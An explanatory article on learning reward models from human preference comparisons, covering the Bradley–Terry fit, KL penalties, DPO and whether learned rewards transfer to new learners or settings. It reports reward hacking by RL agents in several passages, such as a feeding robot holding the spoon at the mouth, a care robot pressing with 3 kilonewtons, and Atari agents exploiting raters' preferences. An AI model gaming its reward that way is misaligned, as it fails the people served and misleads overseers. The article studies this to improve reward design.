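# Learning rewards from human preference comparisons, and whether the learned reward can be reused

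## What problem do preference comparisons solve in reward design, and what would reusing a reward mean?

Preference-based reward learning trains a machine towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down. People compare pairs of behaviours and say which they prefer. A program fits a function to their answers, and an agent then trains using the function's output as its reward. Researchers first built such systems for robots and video games, and the method later became a common step in training language models. After training, the fitted function remains as a file of network weights that took human time to produce. Whether it is useful for anything else is a separate question from whether the first agent learned the task.

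### The parts of the problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. For example, the agent might be a robot arm that must feed a person who cannot lift a spoon. At any moment, the state s includes the arm's joint angles, the position of the person's mouth, and the food on the spoon. The robot takes an action a, such as a small turn of each joint. The environment then moves to the next state s′ according to a rule called the dynamics. This rule is usually probabilistic, since the food may slide off and the person may turn away. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the full record of the resulting states and actions.

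The reward function r(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each step. Training aims to make the return as large as possible, which is the sum of rewards along the trajectory with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, while with γ = 0.5, a reward only nine steps away counts for about 0.2% as much. The same reward function can therefore favour quite different behaviour depending on γ.

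Those numbers are the learning algorithm's only information about the meal, so if the robot should be gentle, they have to depend on how gentle it is.

### How hand-written rewards go wrong

An obvious reward for the feeding robot is 1 for each mouthful eaten and 0 for everything else. Practitioners call such a reward sparse. It expresses the task well but is hard to learn from, because an untrained arm moving at random will almost never deliver a mouthful, and until it does, every policy scores 0. So designers add "dense" terms that reward partial progress.

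Suppose the designer adds 0.1 for every step on which the spoon is close to the mouth. In a session of 200 steps, a competent robot might deliver eight mouthfuls and spend five steps near the mouth for each. If we ignore the discount, that robot earns 8 + 4 = 12, while a robot that brings the spoon to the mouth after ten steps and holds it there earns 19, more than the competent robot, without feeding anybody.

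Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward used in training but badly on the true reward, which expresses what people want. It still occurs when language models write the reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, compared systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it, examines the result and revises the code. Nine of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the reward that came with a walking or crawling benchmark, and raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, but the researchers also scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable reward. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching an itch even though at one point it pressed on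 the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

Designers mostly find their rewards by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had designed the rewards in their driving papers, and all eight who described the process had tuned by hand until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, and then watched 30 people design rewards the same way.

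The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it became thirsty with probability 0.1. A reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The participants, mostly doctoral students and all with some training in reinforcement learning, had an hour to pick the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. A correct answer was to give a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm on offer could learn from that reward, but 97% of the participants added extra terms.

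More than half of the 30 submitted rewards (53%) had a best policy that failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the rewards were valid, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 rewards therefore worked in the first layout and failed in the second.

Booth and colleagues attribute the failures to how participants thought about rewards. Most (83%) set the numbers by asking how good each state is, and only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. This ranking of states looks sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. In the worst layout, the food is nine steps from the water. By a rough calculation, an agent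 that makes the trip gains 0.7 per step over staying put for about ten steps on average before thirst returns, or about 7 in total. It then walks back hungry and thirsty, getting 1.3 less per step than it would have at the water, and loses nearly 12 over the nine steps.

The second failure, fitting a reward to one particular learner, bears directly on reuse. Booth and colleagues took each participant's successive rewards and trained three standard algorithms on all of them. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded an earlier reward that did much better with at least one of the three algorithms. The 68% deserves some caution because a better result with just one algorithm is a generous test for overfitting. However, a larger computation supports the same conclusion. The team ranked 5,196 reward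 functions by how well agents did during training, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. Among 107 rewards compared across four learning algorithms, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Some of this is unsurprising, since changing the discount changes which policy is best, and the experiments all used one toy environment. Still, the results give a baseline for judging learned rewards, because hand-written rewards do not reliably carry over to a new agent or a new layout either. A learned reward that fails to carry over is therefore not necessarily worse than a hand-written one.

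### Why ask for comparisons

The participants in that study presumably knew good behaviour when they saw it, but they had trouble turning that judgement into per-step numbers that would add up correctly. With comparisons, a person says which of two clips is better, and a fitting procedure looks for per-step rewards whose sums over the clips agree with that choice.

People could instead score each clip, but they would have to use the scale consistently across hundreds of clips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning. It is also impractical for a person to reward the robot live, because deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A model fitted to people's comparisons can score the hours that nobody watches.

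Demonstration is the other natural option, and it works when the teacher can do the task with a body like the learner's. A carer can feed a patient, but her joints don't correspond to a robot's, and if the machine has many joints and no human shape, she may have nothing useful to demonstrate. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) argue for preference queries on the grounds that an expert may recognise the right behaviour, or something close to it, without being able to produce it.

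People cannot always recognise success by watching. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters judged from video whether a robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on table-top manipulation but only 0.36 on assistive tasks. According to the researchers, this is because success in assistive tasks depends on things like contact force, which are hard to see. Someone comparing two clips of a feeding robot would likewise struggle to judge how hard the spoon presses on a lip, and no fitting procedure can recover a judgement that the person could not make.

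### From ranked robots to deep networks

The early work came from robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag considered swarms of small robots, where there is no good simulator and nobody knows in advance what each robot should do. In *APRIL* (2012), they explained that the expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate the behaviour, but can often still rank what the robots do.

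Their 2011 method runs in a loop. The robot carries out a candidate policy, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The program describes each policy by the fraction of time the robot spent in each of its typical sensor-and-motor states, then looks for state weights whose weighted sums rank the policies as the expert did. The robot searches for a new policy that has a high sum and differs somewhat from earlier ones, and demonstrates it next. In a maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the rankings directly without fitting anything to them. The "expert" in these tests was a rule that preferred whichever policy got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Programs can produce such synthetic labels, which are comparisons computed from the true objective, faster and more consistently than people can.

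At the same conference, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues presented *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), which ranked individual actions but, as Wilson and colleagues point out, still needed a known reward to do so. Wilson and colleagues shortened what the expert has to watch by showing pairs of short runs from the same starting state, ten steps long in most tasks. Their program chose pairs whose answers would be informative. On a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, 50 chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones, again with an automated expert. However, the program inferred a target policy that the expert was assumed to have in mind, and produced no separate reward that could be optimised elsewhere.

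Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep learning in 2017. They replaced hand-chosen features with neural networks and used non-expert human raters, who compared clips one or two seconds long. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the simulated robots and Atari games they tried, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. The reward model and the policy were trained at the same time, and raters kept providing new comparisons as the policy changed. This setup doesn't require the learned reward to be meaningful on its own after training ends.

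### What it would mean to use a reward again

The hope that a learned reward might be reused predates this work. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to extract a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They described the reward function, rather than the policy, as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The intuition is a good one. A feeding policy is a long list of joint movements, and nearly all of them become wrong if the spoon is longer, but the reward "food in the mouth, no pressure on the lip" still applies. Akrour and colleagues had a similar hope for their ranking-based score, which they called an embedded "system of values". They suggested that a robot might later use it to compensate for worn actuators, but left that for future research.

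But this intuition assumes that one has the right reward, and behaviour in one setting is seldom enough to identify it. Suppose every example shows a patient being fed in the same wheelchair. A reward for food in the mouth fits the examples, and so does a reward for holding the spoon 110 centimetres above the floor. If somebody lowers the chair, the two rewards favour different behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this problem for rewards inferred from demonstrations. Under a wide class of assumptions about the demonstrator, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one after the dynamics or the discount change, even if the change is small. Comparisons carry different information from demonstrations, so the proof does not establish whether the same is true of rewards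 learned from comparisons.

"Reuse" also covers several things that can succeed or fail independently.

The most modest version of reuse, called relearning, keeps the arm, the patient and the goal, and replaces only the learner. A new, randomly initialised agent trains on a frozen reward model, which receives no further comparisons. The new agent starts out clumsy and, as it improves, may pass through behaviour that no rater ever compared. The reward model would then have to score behaviour unlike the behaviour it was trained on. This difference is a distribution shift, and it can arise even when the task is identical.

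With the longer spoon or the lower wheelchair, the goal stays fixed and the dynamics change. People who write rewards by hand know this problem well. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes designers who correct a robot's behaviour in one environment and thereby break it in another. Its method lets people write a separate reward for each environment, then infers a common one. Across a grid world and a robot-arm task, this took 51.4% less time than writing a single reward for all environments. It also reduced policy regret, the amount by which the resulting behaviour falls short of the best possible, by 69.8% in environments the designers had not seen. Evidence from varied environments therefore helps, but a reward model fitted during a single training run usually has evidence from only one.

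Reusing a reward for a different task, such as giving a patient a drink instead of feeding them, is a more awkward idea. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a task as a reward function for a given environment, so by that definition a new task needs a new reward. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats a changed reward and changed dynamics as separate cases of transfer, and when the reward changes, the part worth keeping is the robot's model of the dynamics. Part of the feeding reward, such as its penalty for spills, might still carry over to giving a drink, or training might start from the old reward network and need fewer new comparisons.

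For language models, the state is the text so far, and an action adds the next piece of text. The dynamics only append that piece, so they stay the same, but the kind of prompt or the language model that writes the responses can change. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. An article in Interconnects, a newsletter on machine learning, complained that developers call a reward model good when the chatbot trained on it turns out well, regardless of how accurately it models preferences. The article argued that reward models could be widely used if built properly, and asked for a lab to release a general-purpose one so that outsiders could measure how it behaves.

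## How is a reward fitted to comparisons, and how is a policy trained on it?

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 algorithm trains two neural networks together, a policy and a reward model. The reward model, written r̂, takes the agent's observation and action and outputs a number. Both networks start with random weights, so at first the agent moves at random and receives arbitrary rewards. Both improve as people's comparisons come in.

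### One turn of the loop

As the policy acts in its environment, the program records trajectories, cuts pairs of short segments from them, and shows each pair to a person as video clips. Raters were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge each clip only by what they could see in it. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, "better" meant that the body moved further to the right, with its height as the tiebreaker. Raters played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Most answers took three to five seconds.

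Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The team aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range, about 1.5 seconds for the robots (15 to 60 time steps) and 1.7 seconds for Atari (25 steps).

A rater can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" pairs and refits the reward model to the stored answers. The policy trains on the reward model's outputs as if they were rewards from the environment. Rating, refitting and policy training run in parallel, so the agent keeps training while people answer.

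Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, because the reward keeps changing during training and these methods had worked with changing rewards before. They turned out not to be essential, since Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used deep Q-learning in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Deep Q-learning estimates the value of each action and trains repeatedly on stored experience. Stored rewards would go out of date, so their program computed rewards with the current reward model each time it reused a step.

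### From answers to rewards

A person's answer concerns a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The link between the two is the partial return, which is the sum of r̂ over the steps of a clip. Call the sums for clips A and B R(A) and R(B). The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

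Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The preference formula has no discount factor, which amounts to assuming the rater does not care when in the clip something happens.

Suppose clip A shows the feeding robot bringing a spoonful to the patient's mouth, clip B shows it stopping halfway, and the current reward model gives them sums of 3 and 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. To improve the model, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the following over all stored pairs:

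loss = −μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) − μ(B) log P(B preferred to A)

μ records the person's choice as (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the person agrees with the prediction and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if not.

Each update changes the network's weights to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to R(A) − R(B) has size 0.269 if the person agreed with the network's prediction and 0.731 if the person disagreed, so a surprising answer pushes the rewards harder than an expected one. The push is the same for every step in a clip. If A wins, the reward for the arm's idle first half-second is pushed up as much as the reward for the moment when the food arrives, and a single comparison cannot separate the two. The two rewards diverge only over many comparisons, because the network gives similar scores to similar-looking steps, and idle moments appear in losing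 clips about as often as in winning ones.

### Mistakes and ties

People sometimes press the wrong key, and they do so even when one clip is much better. Under the plain formula, however, the chance of a "wrong" answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between the sums grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Ibarz and colleagues write this as a corrected probability, 0.9P + 0.05, which turns 0.731 into 0.708. In the example the correction makes little difference, but it matters a great deal when the gap is large:

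| R(A) − R(B) | P(A preferred) | Loss if the person chooses A | Loss if the person chooses B | Loss if the person chooses B, with the 10% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 2.882 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 2.995 |

Without the allowance for random answers, one wrong answer on an obvious pair can add as much to the loss as dozens of correct answers, and training will distort the rewards to reduce that loss. The allowance caps the loss from any one answer at −log 0.05, or about 3. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their human raters. A 10% chance of a random answer implies about 5% wrong answers, since half of the random ones are right by luck, so the assumption was at the optimistic end of that range.

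For a tie, μ is (0.5, 0.5), and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.693 when the two sums are equal. Sums of 3 and 2 would give 0.813. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two sums together. This is useful unless nearly every answer is a tie, as happens in games where points are rare, because most pairs of short clips contain no points.

### Ensembles, held-out data and the choice of questions

A few hundred or a few thousand answers are so few that neural networks with quite different rewards can fit them equally well. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models instead of one. They trained each on a random sample of the stored comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. The program normalised each model's output separately and averaged the three to get the reward, which reduces the effect of any one network's quirks.

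The program also held out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, from each network's training. If the loss on these held-out comparisons rose above 1.5 times the training loss, the network was memorising answers, and the program strengthened a penalty on large weights. If the ratio fell below 1.1, it relaxed the penalty.

The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each of the three networks predict which option a person would prefer, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A pair goes to a rater if the networks predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that A wins, but probably not if all three predict 0.5.

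Statisticians measure the value of a question differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the information in one comparison when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The information grows with the difference between the two items' features and is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.197 for the pair with sums of 3 and 2, and only 0.007 when the gap is 5. By this measure, the pair to which all three networks gave a probability of 0.5 could be well worth asking about if the clips differ in many features.

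Choosing pairs by the ensemble's disagreement did not clearly help. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random choice in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice, and the ensemble slowed their reward updates, so they went back to a single network and random pairs.

### When to ask

Christiano and colleagues spread the comparisons over training. If people had given all their answers at the start, they would have judged only an untrained agent's behaviour, and if they had given them all late, the agent would have spent most of its training on a meaningless reward. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. After that, the rate of new questions fell in proportion to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of time steps completed, so it had halved after two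 million steps and fallen to a quarter after six million. For Atari, the first 500 comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the reward model was trained on them before the agent started learning, to reduce the risk that a bad early reward would lock in a bad policy. In the Atari tasks, they also fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers would not outweigh those about current behaviour.

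The team also tried collecting all the answers at the beginning. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and it could not learn the rest because no new comparisons were being collected.

### Why the scale and the zero point are arbitrary

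The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two sums. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every step raises the sum for each 25-step clip by 2.5. The sums of 3 and 2 become 5.5 and 4.5, but the gap stays at 1 and the probability at 0.731. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't show which version is right, however many are collected. The program still needs a zero point, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to have a mean of zero.

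Comparisons alone don't determine the scale of the rewards, because the probability of a choice depends on the rater's consistency as well as the reward gap. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the formula that multiplies the gap by a reliability factor, which is larger for raters whose choices follow the reward more closely. A reliable rater looking at a gap of 1 can then give the same answers as a less reliable one looking at a gap of 2. The ordinary formula fixes the scale by setting this factor to 1. Doubling every reward then raises a gap of 1 to 2 and the probability from 0.731 to 0.881, which the data could contradict. The scale of the learned rewards therefore depends on how consistent the raters are, and more careful raters would produce larger rewards for the same task.

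Synthetic labels that contain no mistakes don't fix the scale of the rewards. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all its rewards always reduces the loss a little further, so the weight penalty and the length of training determine the scale.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, but it affects how well an agent learns, because programmers tune settings such as the learning rate and the bonus for trying varied actions for rewards of a certain size. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, a value they found by experiment, and renormalised the rewards every 100,000 agent steps because training was unstable at the wrong scale.

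The reward's zero point can change which policy is best when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts. This could not happen in the 2017 experiments, because the team had removed early endings. They did so because ending an episode when the robot falls over would reveal part of the task without anyone expressing a preference.

### Language models: one prompt, two responses, one score

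Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adapted the method to language models that had already trained on large amounts of text. A rater reads a prompt x, such as a post to be summarised, and compares possible responses. The reward model is itself a language model, but in place of the layer that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), it has a layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for the whole response y. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which used pairs, the loss for a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ is

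loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

This is the same Bradley–Terry loss, with a single score instead of a sum over a clip. Scores of 3 and 2 still give a probability of 0.731 that the higher-scoring option is preferred.

The two responses answer the same prompt, whereas the robot clips usually began in different states. This leaves the zero point even less settled than before, because adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. A response that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a response to another prompt that scores 2. Developers usually set only one overall zero. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, shifted the scores so that summaries written by people averaged 0.

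Reading a long prompt to judge only two responses wastes the rater's time. Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in many separate updates. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting and saved computation, because the model had to score each response only once.

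Splitting a ranking into pairs treats each pair as if it were a separate judgement. The alternative is to model the whole ranking, as if the rater picked the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods converge to the true reward as data accumulate, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that modelling the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently.

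The labels are noisy in either case. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally difficult and each labeller picked the better response with probability P, two labellers would agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². Setting this to 73% gives a rough estimate for P of 0.84, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 between the scores.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

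The policy starts out as a language model that can already write, usually after training on examples of good responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting problem as much narrower than ordinary reinforcement learning. The program draws a prompt, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends, without discounting. Training maximises

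J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

where E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y from the policy π. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

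With β = 0.1, a response that is 20 times as likely as it was at the start of training is penalized by 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points of reward. The logarithm for a whole response is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, programs usually apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end.

The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

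π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose only two responses are possible, the starting model gives them equal probability, and they score 3 and 2. With β = 1, the best policy gives the first response 73.1% of the time, which is also the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers it. With β = 0.1, it does so 99.995% of the time. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. Replacing the reward model without adjusting β can therefore make the policy favor high-scoring responses much more or much less strongly, even if both reward models rank every response identically.

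The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, raters judged only the style, so the task also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. When the team trained a policy without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment score to reward cheerful text, it produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

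A bug showed what each of the two terms does. It reversed the sign of the reward, which by itself would usually have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. The policy stayed fluent and learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, because raters had been told to give such text the lowest ratings. The researchers discovered this only after training had finished, because they had been asleep.

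A fixed β can leave two otherwise identical runs at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target distance and had the program adjust β automatically by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the policy was too far from the starting model and lowering it when it was too close. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to text from its original training. Without this term, the policy got worse at several standard language tests.

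### Fitting the policy without a reward model, and training in batches

The formula for the best policy can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when two responses answer the same prompt. Direct Preference Optimization, a method from 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. The only reward left to reuse is the one implied by the ratio of two language models' probabilities. According to Liu and colleagues, the method is much simpler to implement, but an explicit reward model can perform better when data are scarce or the assumptions are wrong.

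Developers who train a reward model generally keep it separate from the policy. Ziegler and colleagues could not get the two to share one network because they had far less data for the reward (at most 60,000 labelled examples) than for the policy (two million episodes). Ibarz and colleagues also found that sharing weights made training unstable.

Ziegler and colleagues first followed the 2017 design, collecting labels during training and refitting the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. This improved their summaries, but a bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time they identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. They recommended working in batches instead: collect comparisons, fit the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, and then collect comparisons of the new policy's responses. *Learning to summarize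 from human feedback* adopted this scheme. Ouyang and colleagues could also repeat the cycle, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. With language models, then, the policy typically trains against a frozen reward, and within a batch only the penalty keeps its responses near the ones that people compared.

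## How well does the method work as a way of designing rewards?

A learned reward is easiest to judge on a task that already has a true reward. Researchers hide the true reward from the agent, train it on comparisons alone, and measure how much of the true reward it earns. Christiano and colleagues did this with eight simulated robots and seven Atari games, while people kept supplying comparisons during training. They also trained some agents on the true reward and others on synthetic labels computed from it.

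### Robots, games and a backflip

With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic labels, which were generated from the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robots did slightly better than those trained on the true reward itself. The researchers suspect this was because the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to high reward, much like the dense terms that designers add by hand.

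On Ant, a four-legged robot, training worked clearly better with human labels than with synthetic ones. The instructions told raters to prefer an upright robot and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it guided learning less well. Whoever wrote the instructions therefore deserves part of the credit. There is also less evidence for human labels than for synthetic ones, with one run per task instead of five, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the eight robots.

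The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Agents trained on synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong, reached that level slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

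The results for Enduro and Qbert stood out. Enduro is a racing game that gives points for passing cars, which an agent driving at random rarely manages. The 2017 learner therefore struggled with both the true score and the synthetic labels. Human raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they trained beat the one trained on the true score. Deep Q-learning does about as well as the human-trained agent using the score alone, so the raters had made up for a weakness in the 2017 learner. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent trained by people never beat the first level. The researchers think short clips of this game may be too confusing to judge.

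The method is most useful for tasks that have no existing reward. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the one-legged Hopper robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. A car in the game Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300, although changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and their evidence of success is video.

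Labelling cost little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. By contrast, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni report in *Argumentative Reward Learning* (2022) that they spent about ten hours writing a reward by hand for a small maze, including time spent tuning other settings.

### Adding demonstrations

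A comparison carries very little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person comparing clips provides only a few hundred bits per hour. Raters also can't choose good behavior if the agent never produces any. To help with both problems, the team used existing recordings of an expert game tester playing three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent first imitated the expert, then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons. In most of these experiments, a program supplied the comparisons.

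In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare and the player has to explore to find them, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Qbert, an agent trained with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. With about 1,000 comparisons, agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong, the expert lost by eight points on average, but the trained agent won by 19.

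The team also compared these agents with agents trained on the same demonstrations and the true score. The agents with the learned reward scored 62% to 79% as many points in Beamrider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Qbert, 33% in Hero, 27% in Breakout and 4% in Seaquest. They scored higher than the other agents in Pong and Private Eye. This is a hard test because the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the true score covered all of it. But the labels were synthetic, and some were generated automatically by ranking the expert's clips above the agent's early attempts.

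A low score can come from the learning algorithm rather than a bad reward. Without demonstrations, deep Q-learning scored 3,000 in Beamrider and 1,600 in Enduro, while the policy-gradient algorithm from 2017 scored 10,000 in Beamrider and 0 in Enduro. Both had several thousand synthetic comparisons, so much of the difference probably comes from the algorithm.

### When raters try to steer the agent

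When people did the labelling instead of the program, results were similar in most games, better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Labelling mistakes explain part of the drop in Montezuma's Revenge, which is unusually sensitive to them, but the raters had also tried to teach the agent how to play.

In Montezuma's Revenge, raters marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's own score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

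This is the same problem as with the spoon held at the patient's mouth. Suppose raters prefer clips in which the character walks towards a ladder. The reward model then rewards those steps, and the agent can keep collecting rewards by stepping back and walking forward again, whereas climbing the ladder would end those rewards. Rewarding similar progress worked in Enduro, probably because a car that keeps gaining on the traffic ahead eventually passes it.

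### What the designer still decides

Raters supply the preferences, but someone still has to decide what they should look for and what they see.

The instructions given to raters can contain much of the reward. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, Christiano and colleagues told raters that being near the target for part of a clip and far away for the rest is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. A reward that subtracts the squared distance at each step would produce that preference, but one that subtracts the distance itself would not. With squared distances, two steps at distances 0 and 2 give a total penalty of 4, while two steps at distance 1 give a penalty of 2. In Enduro, changing one line of the instructions changed the task from overtaking other cars to staying level with them.

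Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame of video. Short clips can also obscure important differences. In Qbert, the reward model that Ibarz and colleagues trained on human feedback did not reliably distinguish covering one tile from covering two over 25 steps, though it tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps.

The designer also chooses the reward model's inputs. Both teams blacked out the score on the Atari screen so that the network could not infer the reward from it. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues removed the built-in penalty for large joint forces, since raters cannot see forces in a video. A designer who wants a robot to move gently or save energy would have to add such a term by hand.

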